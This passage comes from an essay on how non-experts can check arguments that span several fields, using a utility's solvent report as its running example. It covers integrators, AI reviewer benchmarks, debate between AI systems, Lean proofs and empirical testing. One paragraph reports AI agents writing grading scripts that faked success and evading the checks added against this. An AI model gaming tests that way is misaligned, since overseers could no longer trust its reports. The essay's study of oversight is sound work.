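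| An advanced detector for muons, a type of particle | Its impressive specifications are irrelevant in this collider | Simpler plastic bars replaced it |
| An estimate for a method of identifying particles | It was wrong by a factor of two | The estimate changed |

Short questions, such as "How thick is the cryostat?" (the vessel in the first row), revealed some of these faults. The AI system often had the relevant knowledge but had not made the connection. For example, when the physicist asked why argon is useful in a certain type of detector, the system left out one of the main reasons, then explained it correctly once he named it.

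Young also reports that issues the physicist did not raise went unexamined because the AI system rarely brought up concerns on its own. The system seldom defended its position when he challenged it, so its agreement was poor evidence that he was right. An integrator who questions an AI system should therefore confirm important corrections elsewhere.

The study is encouraging about what one well-informed reader can find, but it doesn't show that an outsider could do the same. The physicist had long experience designing detectors, and all the parts belonged to his own field. He asked other experts how much power a certain sensor would use, and they could not commit to an estimate for one way of running it. Nobody has yet tested the revised design in a full simulation, so some of his corrections might be wrong. The AI system had no access to the web, and a newer system might raise more problems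 unprompted.

### Whether an integrator only moves the trust

An integrator is a narrow expert too. If she is a hydrogeologist, she may know no more toxicology than the utility's directors do, and the directors can't check her work any better than they can check the toxicologist's. Adding her would then seem to help little, because the directors would be trusting five people instead of four.

Finding a mismatch between two fields takes less knowledge than judging either of them. Someone with no expertise in gardening or engineering can still ask a gardener whether 120 kilograms is the weight of wet soil, and ask an engineer whether the roof has to carry soil when it is wet. The experts can also check any mismatch this person reports. If the hydrogeologist has supposedly supplied a peak and the toxicologist needs an average, each expert can confirm the part about their own work.

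This reply answers the objection when the integrator reports a fault, but the objection still holds when she says that a seam is sound, because the directors then have to trust that she asked the right questions. Some mismatches also take considerable knowledge to find. She would have to know some statistics, for example, to see that the economist might need the mean of the possible risks instead of the central estimate.

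Even a mediocre integrator can be worth having. In the earlier example, with four fragments at 95 percent and three unchecked seams at 85, the argument had a 0.50 chance of being sound. Suppose the integrator finds 70 percent of the faulty seams and the specialists correct them. The share of faulty seams falls from 15 to 4.5 percent, and the total rises to

0.95⁴ × 0.955³ = 0.71

If she finds only 30 percent of the faulty seams, the total is 0.58, almost the same as the 0.59 from having all four specialists recheck their work, which would probably cost more.

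### Appointing an integrator

The utility could proceed as follows:

1. **Appoint the integrator before the specialists begin.** She should not have written the argument or have a stake in the decision, and she needs the authority to reopen any fragment.
2. **Choose her for the seams.** The claim map shows which fields meet where most of the money is at stake. Somebody who knows one of those fields well and the other a little is a good candidate. If nobody covers every seam, appoint two or three people and give each seam one named owner.
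3. **Try her out.** Give each candidate a short argument with a few deliberate mismatches in it and see how many she finds. Real mismatches may be harder to find than planted ones, so this probably gives a flattering estimate.
4. **Question both sides of each seam separately.** She asks what the chair of a panel would ask. If the answers differ, she brings the two together, and they write down what they agree on. She does not overrule either of them within her own field.
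5. **Hide the bottom line.** Until the specialists have finished their corrections, she tells them only how much each one changes the result in percentage terms.
6. **Put all the corrections into one calculation.** She does this even if each one looks harmless alone.
7. **Check her work.** Somebody else examines a few of the seams she has passed, chosen at random.
8. **Have her sign for every seam.** She lists each one as matched, corrected, conditional or unexamined, and the conclusion carries any open conditions with it.

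For a small decision, one person might do all this in an afternoon with the specialists' forms and a phone. For the treatment plant, several weeks would be reasonable.

The integrator fills in a report for each seam. The one for the first seam of the solvent report might look like this:

| Entry | What the integrator writes |
| --- | --- |
| Seam | The concentration of solvent, which the hydrogeologist supplies and the toxicologist needs to calculate the risk. |
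| What the number means | 50 micrograms per litre is the highest wet-season reading in any of twelve wells. |
| What it needs to mean | The average concentration in tap water over a lifetime. |
| Units and period | The units match. The periods do not. |
| Caveats that affect the next step | Nobody has measured the solvent at the tap. |
| Shared sources | The computer model was adjusted to fit the well samples, so it does not count as separate evidence. |
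| Correction | Use the annual average of 20 micrograms per litre. |
| Effect on the benefit | A fall of 60 percent alone, or 87 percent together with the correction to the cancer risk. |
| Who judged the seam | The hydrogeologist and the toxicologist, first separately and then together. |
| Disagreement | The hydrogeologist expects the average to stay the same. The toxicologist wants new samples every year. |
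| Status | Conditional on measurements at the tap. |
| Signed | The integrator's name and the date. |

The person answerable for the whole argument should fill in a report even if nobody could judge whether the parts from different disciplines fit together. Most entries will be blank, so the directors can see what they would be taking on trust.

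## Using machines to check the whole argument

An integrator who checks the solvent report has to know something about hydrogeology, toxicology, demography and economics. An AI system has learned from texts in all four fields and can read the whole report in minutes, for a few dollars. It could question every point where one field relies on another, put all the corrections into one calculation and look for claims that nobody covers. Before relying on it, the utility would want to know how many real faults it finds, how many it reports that don't exist, and whether it overlooks the same ones as the system that wrote the report.

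### Finding errors in scientific papers

Researchers usually test AI reviewers on papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early benchmark called SPOT, made up of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of them. Only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports to find each known error.

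Scores have risen a lot since then, but better models explain only part of the rise. In 2026, Google tested a review tool on part of SPOT. The tool divides a paper into sections, has AI agents examine each section with access to the whole paper, and merges their reports. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report that it found 26 of 29 errors (89.7 percent), while a single request to the same model found 16. But they used only errors in equations and proofs, and o3 had already found 62.6 percent of SPOT's errors of that type in four attempts. They also graded less strictly than Son and colleagues.

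Google also offered the tool to people submitting papers to a machine learning conference. Of the 733 who answered a survey, 35 percent said it had found a substantial gap in their theory, and 65 percent said its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

Most of the newer benchmarks plant errors in real papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The 11 systems on his leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the papers, and he did not check how many were right. Litvak reports a best result of 71.6 percent on a similar test in eight subjects. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which ran that test, inspected 40 of its planted errors and judged that seven were not clearly errors, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100 percent.

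All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. He had deleted a statement from one paper that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. A report has the same kind of fault if it leaves out whether the treatment plant removes the solvent.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether machines can check the points where one discipline relies on another. They planted 357 errors of four types in 30 recent papers and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. In one type, the paper misreports a source, for example by changing a number or attributing a method to the wrong work. To find such an error, a reviewer usually has to compare what the source says with how the paper uses it.

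| Planted error | Best result in astrophysics | Best result in machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General, such as contradictions | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Misreported source | 46.7% | 60.0% |

Reviewers often missed even blatant citation errors. In astrophysics, the ten better reviewers caught on average only 24 percent of the worst ones, such as reversing a cited paper's conclusion.

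Opening the cited papers helped, but the systems did so only when required. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to read the sources, and it caught 46.7 percent of the errors, as the table shows. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have fetched the same papers but never did, and it caught at most 26.7 percent. In machine learning, two models that could not look anything up still caught 57.8 percent, apparently because their training had covered the literature. Skepthical's citation checker missed errors mainly because it had not selected the claims containing them for checking.

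The utility can avoid that last problem by giving the AI reviewer a claim map along with the report and requiring a verdict on every seam. Ma (2026) argues in *Toward an Engineering of Science* that prose makes it hard for both machines and people to see how claims depend on one another. Telling the reviewer what to look for also helps. When Zubeldia and colleagues added a short description of the four types of error to the instructions, the share of these errors caught by three leading models rose by 8 to 38 percentage points. In astrophysics, though, false alarms rose from under 10 percent of complaints to between 17 and 27 percent.

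Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among papers without planted errors, 30 percent of these complaints were clearly false for astrophysics papers and 67 percent for machine learning papers. A utility that receives such a complaint should have someone confirm it before changing the report.

Two reviewers can do much better than one if they miss different errors. Skepthical and Claude Code caught almost unrelated sets of errors in numbers and sources. Together, they would catch about 98 percent of the numerical errors and only about 60 percent of the misreported sources in the astrophysics papers.

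These results probably overstate how well AI reviewers would check an argument like the solvent report. Each paper belonged to a single field, and Son and colleagues excluded errors that a reader could find only with outside material. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, AI models also planted the errors and decided which ones the reviewers had caught, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

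### Checking every step or judging the whole

An AI reviewer can read a whole argument and decide whether it is convincing, or it can check each step separately. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its system, also called Theoria, rewrites an answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. The system must justify each change from one state to the next with a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. AI judges then check whether each justification accounts for the whole change. If a step fails and the system can't repair it, Theoria declines to certify the answer.

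In the solvent report, one state might list $286 million of harm from the solvent, and the next might list $286 million of harm that the plant will prevent. Nothing in the report justifies this change, because nobody has shown that the plant removes the solvent. A person reading the prose could easily miss the change.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on 95 machine-written proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. In 32 of them, the error was a premise that the argument needed but never stated. Step-by-step judges caught 29 of these, while the same model judging each proof as a whole caught 20. The step-by-step judges also caught slightly more invented citations. The two approaches did equally well at catching wrong arithmetic, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems.

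On 185 expert-level questions, Theoria certified 105 answers, 96 of which matched the answer key. Two AI models that judged answers as a whole, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, were about as accurate. Of the 105 answers that Claude Opus rated highest, 97 were correct, as were 98 of the 105 that Codex rated highest.

But the methods mostly failed on different questions. Saldivar and Slivinski measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of errors two methods share divided by the number of distinct errors they make in total. Theoria and Opus shared two of their 14 distinct errors, for an index of 0.14. Theoria and Codex shared four of 11, for an index of 0.36.

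Figures this low can arise by chance, so they don't show that each method is good at what the other is bad at. The system that answered the questions got 30 of the 185 wrong. If two judges each accepted eight of those 30 wrong answers at random, they would have about two in common. Theoria's errors therefore look roughly independent of Opus's and somewhat related to Codex's. The numbers are also small, and the paper counts eight wrong answers for Theoria in this comparison but nine in its main results.

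Requiring the methods to agree makes the certified answers more reliable and leaves fewer of them:

| Who has to accept an answer | Certified | Wrong | Share of questions covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theoria alone | 105 | 9 | 56.8% |
| Theoria and Codex | 86 | 4 | 46.5% |
| Theoria and Opus | 77 | 3 | 41.6% |
| All three | 67 | 2 | 36.2% |
| Any two of the three | 109 | 7 | 58.9% |

Requiring Opus to agree removed six of Theoria's nine wrong answers, but also 22 of its 96 right ones. Accepting an answer when any two methods agreed gave slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than Theoria alone. A utility about to spend $90 million may still prefer to require all three methods to agree, because it can send any report that fails this test to human specialists.

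Saldivar and Slivinski also say that this kind of check can't detect when a term's meaning shifts over several steps that are each justified on their own. If Theoria recorded the hydrogeologist's result as "the concentration is 50 micrograms per litre", every later step would pass, because the dose does follow from that concentration. If it recorded "the highest wet-season reading is 50 micrograms per litre", a judge could see that the next step treated a peak as an average. Step-by-step checking can therefore catch an error made when a result passes from one discipline to another, but only if somebody has written out what each figure means.

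### When the author and the reviewer are alike

Many people will have one AI system write a report and a similar one review it. If the first system makes a mistake because it learned something false, a reviewer trained on much the same texts may have learned the same thing. Planted errors can't be used to measure how often this happens, because they are inserted deliberately into somebody else's paper and don't come from what the writing system learned.

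Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70 percent of the errors in a report. If their misses are independent, together they miss 9 percent. Now suppose that 20 percent of the errors rest on a false belief both reviewers share, so both miss them, and that each reviewer independently catches 87.5 percent of the rest. Each still catches 70 percent overall, so testing either one alone would not reveal the difference. But together they now miss about 21 percent, and adding more reviewers with the same belief could not bring that below 20 percent.

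It therefore seems sensible to choose a reviewer from a different developer. Litvak found no additional errors by running the same model three times, but pooling models from three developers raised the total from 71 to 91. Repetition helped in the older SPOT test, however, where o3's score rose from 18.4 percent with one attempt to 37.8 percent with four. Models from different developers still learn from many of the same books and papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked from separate data.

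Letting one system do the work and also design the test is riskier still. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes language models whose developers had an AI agent prepare programming tasks and write the scripts that graded the solutions. The agent often wrote scripts that reported success without running any real tests, because this was easier. The developers added automatic checks for such scripts, but agents found ways around them, so a separate model now reads each script and the record of its run.

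Showing reviewers different material also makes them differ. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent drafts a document, a "Corroborator" compares the draft with its sources, and a "Critic" judges the argument without access to them. The software enforces this restriction. Waites argues that a reader who knows the sources finds it hard to judge a draft independently of them. For instance, someone who has seen only the report would have to ask what "50" measures, but a hydrogeologist who has read the survey may not notice that the report never explains it.

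Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Quality scores rose by an average of 79 percent between the first draft and the accepted one. Waites acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment, so nobody knows whether a Critic with full access would have done as well. All the agents came from one family of models, and the system drafted the paper about itself, with Waites directing and correcting it.

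The utility could adapt the idea by giving three AI reviewers different material. One would get the report and all its sources. Another would get only the conclusion and work backwards from it, as an independent map-maker would. The third would get the two specialists' descriptions of the figure at each seam, without the report's persuasive prose, and check whether they match. Somebody would still have to compare the reviewers' answers.

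### Two systems arguing before a judge

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either of them. Each system has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find it. In a 2018 experiment that Waites recounts, a program had to recognize handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debating systems chose which pixels it saw.

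Debate could work well on the solvent report. An opponent could point out that 50 micrograms per litre is the highest reading on a certain page of the survey and that the toxicologist's formula needs an average. To check this, the judge would only have to read that page and ask the toxicologist whether the formula needs an average.

This works only if the opponent can locate the fault. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a long argument can have a false conclusion although nobody, including the system that wrote it, can tell which step is wrong. Cross-examining the system then doesn't help, because it isn't concealing the error.

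Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. An honest opponent has found that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps by reaching the answer another way, but can't locate the faulty step. The judge has time to examine only one step. If the opponent picks that step at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the judge finds it sound and sides with the author.

Examining more steps helps slowly. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the argument is as likely to be flawed as not, and that a flawed argument has one false step:

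| Steps examined, all sound | Chance that the argument is still flawed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 9% |

The opponent could tell the judge that one of the 100 steps must be wrong, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this complaint, no long argument can win, including correct ones, but if the judge ignores it, a dishonest author can win by making a false argument long enough.

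### Giving each step a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover may then argue that one of the estimates is too high or too low. The two systems repeat the procedure on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check.

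In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 0.99. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The prover would have to show that some estimate is wrong, but it can't identify the false step either. The estimator succeeds as long as a prover of similar ability can't find the errors in its estimates, which is much easier than finding the false step.

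Even if all 100 steps are true, an honest prover's conclusion again gets only 37 percent when the estimator gives each step 0.99. The prover gains very little by showing that one of the estimates should have been 1. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion barely changes in probability when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, a conclusion that needed only 90 of the 100 claims to hold would be practically certain at 0.99 each.

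A chain in which every link is necessary becomes less stable as it gets longer. With the solvent report's four fragments and three seams at 0.99 each, the combined probability would still be 93 percent, but it would fall quickly if the map-maker split each part into many steps. Anyone who wants a conclusion to survive this kind of debate should look for separate lines of support, or for a result that doesn't depend on every detail. The guarantee is a theorem about idealized players, so it shows what the rules reward, but not whether training would produce systems that play this way, or how many true conclusions in practice have a stable argument that a prover can find.

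A flaw that spans several fields may be easy or very hard to settle by debate. The peak reading in the solvent report is an easy case, because the judge only has to compare two specialists' answers. The opponent needs to know both fields well enough to notice the mismatch, and an AI system may know them better than any available person.

A flaw is much harder to find if it is spread across many steps. Suppose a report has 100 steps, 25 in each of four fields, and each step overstates its result by 1 percent. Each specialist would find her part about 28 percent too high, which may be well within the normal uncertainty of her field. But the errors multiply to a factor of 2.7, so a reported benefit of $200 million would be $74 million, less than the plant costs. No single step is wrong enough for an opponent to win a debate about it. Only somebody who looked at all the steps together would notice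 that the errors are in the same direction.

### Proofs that a small program can check

When somebody writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called a *kernel* checks each inference against fixed rules. The reader has to trust only the kernel, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. A proof with one invalid inference among 100 fails, even if neither its author nor an opponent could have found the fault. For deductions, this solves the problem of obfuscated arguments.

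This lets people accept a proof from a system they don't trust. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean proofs. It said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A mathematician has to follow the argument herself unless the manuscript has a complete Lean proof, in which case she can rely on Lean's kernel to check the deductions and concentrate on what the theorem states.

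She still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript says in words. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A textbook exercise applies to both the real and the complex numbers, but a reader can tell this only from a definition elsewhere in the book. A formal version of the exercise covered just the complex numbers. Experts included it in a collection of correct translations, and other experts later found the mistake. The kernel could not have caught this, because the narrower statement is also valid mathematics.

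Feng and colleagues asked eight AI models to find such mismatches in 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in only 34.3 percent of the faulty pairs. It did so in 4.5 percent of pairs with two or more defects, which implies a rate of about 70 percent for pairs with just one. The drop may be partly due to the grading, since a model that described two defects as one got credit for only one. But a reader who stopped after finding one error in the solvent report would still conclude that the plant was worthwhile, because correcting either error alone leaves it looking that way.

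The models also tended to be overconfident. When Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text, 85 statements became impossible to judge, but the best model recognized this for only 28.2 percent of them. An AI reviewer may likewise give a confident verdict on a seam when the report doesn't contain enough information to judge it. The utility could ask the reviewer to quote the passage that supports its verdict, and treat the seam as unexamined if it can't.

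Similar defects can go unnoticed in large formal proofs for weeks. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to write a difficult result from theoretical computer science in Lean. The project's records list three shortcuts in how it had stated its results. In the first, a theorem assumed something very close to what it was supposed to prove, and one form of this shortcut went unreported for 31 days. The second lasted 29 days. An automated reviewer flagged the third before it was added to the project, but it was added anyway.

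A formal proof of the solvent report's calculation would add little. The arithmetic was right from the start, and Lean would confirm that a concentration of 50 micrograms per litre, together with the other figures, leads to a benefit of $286 million. A more careful translation into Lean could define "highest reading" and "lifetime average" as different kinds of quantity, so that using one in place of the other would produce an error, just as adding kilograms to metres can. This would check the seam between the disciplines, but somebody would have to realize that the distinction mattered before writing the definitions.

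A formal proof also cannot show that a measurement is right. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios was using an AI model to predict boiling points when its results kept differing from those in a widely used reference database. He assumed the model was wrong until he looked up the original papers and found errors in the database. Some inaccurate measurements had passed from century-old studies into modern reference works. A formal proof that took one of these values as a premise would still have been valid, and the kernel would have accepted it with either the wrong value or the correct one.

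## Testing the conclusion without following the argument

The mistakes in the boiling-point database were discovered because a model's predictions differed from the recorded values. A reader can check some arguments the same way, by comparing their conclusions with something she can measure. If the family had soaked a tray of soil and weighed it before planting, they would have found that the garden was too heavy for the roof, even if nobody had noticed that the gardener's figure was for dry soil. Such a test checks the fragments and seams together, because an error in any of them can show up in the result.

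### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold closes the small arteries of the fingers and cuts off their blood supply. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other effects on the blood and its vessels. The other reported unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's. The two groups did not cite each other, and apparently nobody had connected them in print. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

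The two groups of papers are joined by the assumption that fish oil changes the blood in the way these patients need, and by enough to matter. Neither group could settle whether it does. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) write in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that joining two literatures is meant to draw attention to a link worth investigating, not to "prove" it. One of their later cases shows why. Direct evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but papers on another of its effects implied that it could make patients' thinking worse. Both could be true, and only a trial could show which effect was larger.

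A trial of fish oil soon followed. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. After 12 weeks, everyone took olive oil for five more weeks. At the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, the researchers exposed the patients' hands to water as cold as 10°C and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger.

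In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks (p = 0.04). The gain was greatest in primary Raynaud's, the form without an underlying disease. Among patients with this form who had an attack at the start, five of the 11 who took fish oil had none at a later visit, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. In the coldest water, the fish-oil patients with primary Raynaud's also had finger blood pressure 32 millimetres of mercury higher. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma, did not benefit.

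This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The first result compares the fish-oil group with itself, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the oil. The researchers give p = 0.05 for the difference between five of 11 and one of nine. But Fisher's exact test, a common choice for such small numbers, gives a 12 percent probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of fish oil.

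The trial also left much of Swanson's reasoning untested. The times, pressures and blood flow it measured don't show whether the patients' blood became less viscous, and fish oil might have kept the arteries open in some other way. Swanson's argument was about Raynaud's patients in general, so it also doesn't explain why only those with the primary form should benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, drew the modest conclusion from the trial that separate literatures are potential sources of new knowledge.

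Later evidence has not settled whether fish oil works for Raynaud's. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled trials of alternative treatments for the condition, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were poor, so this doesn't show fish oil is useless. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a more recent review, still cites the 1989 trial when it suggests that fish oil may reduce symptoms.

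One success is also weak evidence of how often such inferences are right. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that ranked candidate topics by how many intermediate topics connected them to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th. The fish-oil trial alone cannot show how many of the thousand candidates ranked above it would also pass a trial.

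### An audit of three Kosmos hypotheses

In the accuracy study of Kosmos, experts judged its statements one at a time. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) instead audited three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology. They recalculated each claimed relationship from the public data that Kosmos had used, and tested whether randomly chosen genes would do as well. They didn't need to decide whether the biological explanation behind each claim was convincing.

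The first hypothesis concerned p53, a protein that switches on other genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos claimed that the activity of five DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell's p53 system responds. The audit went as follows:

1. For each of four human cell lines, average the activity of the five genes before irradiation. This is the DNA-damage score.
2. For each line, average how much nine genes that p53 controls increased their activity six hours after irradiation. This is the p53 response.
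3. Rank the four lines by each number and calculate how well the rankings agree. The rank correlation was −0.40, so lines with higher scores responded slightly less.
4. Pick five genes at random, calculate a score from them instead, and correlate it with the same p53 responses. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Count how many random sets gave a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.40. The answer was 75.6 percent, which gives an *empirical p-value* of 0.756.

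Nusrat and Nusrat used the same approach for the other two hypotheses. One was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly radiation turns certain groups of genes down or up in breast cancer cells. The other was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well | Verdict |
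| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA-damage score predicts p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts how far one group of genes is turned down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how far another group is turned up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| 12 genes predict the order in which patients relapse | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% | Uncertain |
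| The same 12 genes have a large effect on the risk of relapse | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% | Uncertain |

Concordance is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the one with the higher score relapses first, so guessing would give 0.5. The hazard ratio means the relapse rate was 2.46 times as high for each extra unit of the score. More than a third of random sets produced a hazard ratio at least as large, even though an ordinary significance test gives this one a p-value of 0.007, which would satisfy most readers.

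Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, compared how well 47 published sets of genes and random sets of the same size predicted patients' outcomes. Only 18 of the published sets did better than 95 percent of the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Random sets can do well because many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, so almost any dozen genes may carry some information about a patient's prospects.

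Some of the audit's verdicts are weaker than they look. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those rankings give a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance in two of the 24, or about 8 percent of the time, so the first hypothesis had almost no chance of passing at the usual 5 percent level even if it was true. It would be fairer to call that hypothesis "unsupported" than "refuted".

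The support for CDO1 has a different weakness, which is that Kosmos had already searched the same 16 cell lines. If it picked CDO1 partly because of a strong correlation there, the auditors were bound to find that correlation again. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1, so Kosmos could have named any of them and passed. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data and that their tests show association, not causation. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* shows that a result can fail on new data. A computer tuned sets of genes to one group of patients until the sets had hazard ratios above 20, but the same sets predicted nothing in other groups.

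The 12 genes may also be better than the last row of the table suggests. A hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score, and Nusrat and Nusrat don't describe putting all the scores on a common scale. A random set whose score barely varies between patients could get a large ratio by chance.

Even so, two people examined three hypotheses with fairly simple statistics and found good reason to doubt most of Kosmos's claims. They did not find where its reasoning went wrong, but a reader who only wants to know whether to rely on a claim may not need to.

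### Checking against something already known

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes how Padhi checked mathematics that was largely beyond Padhi's own understanding. Padhi had taken one university course in multivariable calculus. Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs and the code, while Padhi chose the problems, ran the programs and looked for errors. Claude's wrong output was as fluent as its right output, so Padhi made it a rule to compare every derivation with a quantity independently known to be correct, as early and with as little effort as possible.

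One argument was a chain of five steps, and Padhi and Claude had verified each step only against the one before. A script of about twenty lines then compared the result of the whole chain with five values established by other means and two more that had not been used to build it, and all seven agreed. Padhi says that checking a construction against itself, or against another with the same assumptions, is not validation. The specialists on the solvent report would be checking it against itself in much the same way if each confirmed only that her calculation followed from the previous specialist's figure.

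Padhi used two other precautions that also work in other subjects. Before applying a new tool to an open problem, Padhi tried it on a solved one, which exposed a library routine that failed on its own published examples. Padhi also ran some checks that were supposed to fail. In one, the program left out part of a formula and got the wrong answer, as expected, which showed that the answer depended on that part.

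The account covers only one person's work, in a field with many exact known values. One pattern in the paper held for five consecutive cases and failed at the sixth, so agreement on a few values can mislead. Still, the account suggests that someone who can't follow an argument can catch many of its errors if she has the right numbers.

### Measuring the solvent at the tap

For the solvent report, the utility needs a prediction that would fail if a seam were wrong. The report's calculation assumes that people drink water containing 50 micrograms of solvent per litre, year after year, so samples taken from taps around the town over a year should average about 50. That prediction fails if the 50 is a peak, if the survey was wrong, or if the town's filter removes some of the solvent, and the utility doesn't have to suspect any of these in advance. Predicting that at least one well will reach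 50 micrograms per litre next wet season wouldn't help, because that would come true even though the report has mistaken a peak for an average.

Suppose the utility samples ten taps every month, starting in the dry season, and the monthly averages in micrograms per litre are 8, 8, 10, 12, 15, 25, 50, 42, 30, 18, 12 and 10. The average for the year is 20, so the prediction fails. If the utility had sampled only in the two wettest months, the average would have been 46, and it would probably have thought the report was right. At $200 a sample, the year's sampling costs $24,000. For a little more, the utility can follow Padhi's example and check whether the laboratory's readings are reliable by also sending it unlabelled samples of clean water and of water with a known amount of solvent.

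The utility should fix the pass mark before it sees any results. To test the seam, it might require an average within 20 percent of 50. To decide about the plant, it has to know the lowest average at which the plant would still pay for itself, which depends on the figure it uses for the cancer risk:

| Cancer risk per mg/kg/day | Lowest average concentration at which the plant pays |
| --- | --- |
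| 0.1, the toxicologist's upper estimate | 16 micrograms per litre |
| 0.05, if the mean is half the upper estimate | 32 |
| 0.033, her central estimate | 47 |

An average of 20 passes on the first row and fails on the other two. If the directors chose the row after seeing the result, supporters of the plant could reasonably argue for caution and opponents for realism. Nusrat and Nusrat's 12 genes pose the same problem, since they pass by one measure and fail by the other. Their checklist for auditing AI claims includes setting thresholds, but this helps little if the auditor sets them after seeing the result.

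The best test to run first is usually the easiest one that could change the decision. Asking the toxicologist which of her estimates suits the economist's calculation takes only a phone call, so that comes first, and her answer may shorten the sampling. If the utility settles on the central estimate, the plant needs an average of 47. The first six months average 13, so the other six would have to average about 81, well above the highest reading in any of the wells, and the utility could reasonably stop sampling after the first six months.

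When two expensive tests could each rule out the plant, the utility should start with the one that has the higher chance of ruling it out per dollar. Suppose the tap samples cost $24,000 and have a 40 percent chance of ruling it out, while a small trial version of the plant costs $500,000 and has a 30 percent chance of showing that it doesn't remove the solvent. Sampling first costs $324,000 on average, because there is a 60 percent chance that the utility will also have to pay for the trial. Starting with the trial costs about $517,000 on average. If the samples don't rule out the plant, the trial is still worth running, because none of the four specialists can judge whether the treatment works, and a few weeks of measurements could make up for some of the missing expertise.

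A failed test shows that the argument contains an error, but not where. If the argument is a chain and the utility can measure the intermediate results, it can start with the middle one. In a chain of eight steps with one mistake, a correct value after the fourth step means the mistake is in the second half, and two more measurements will find the step. Without such measurements, the specialists have to recheck the whole argument.

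### Conclusions that nobody can test in time

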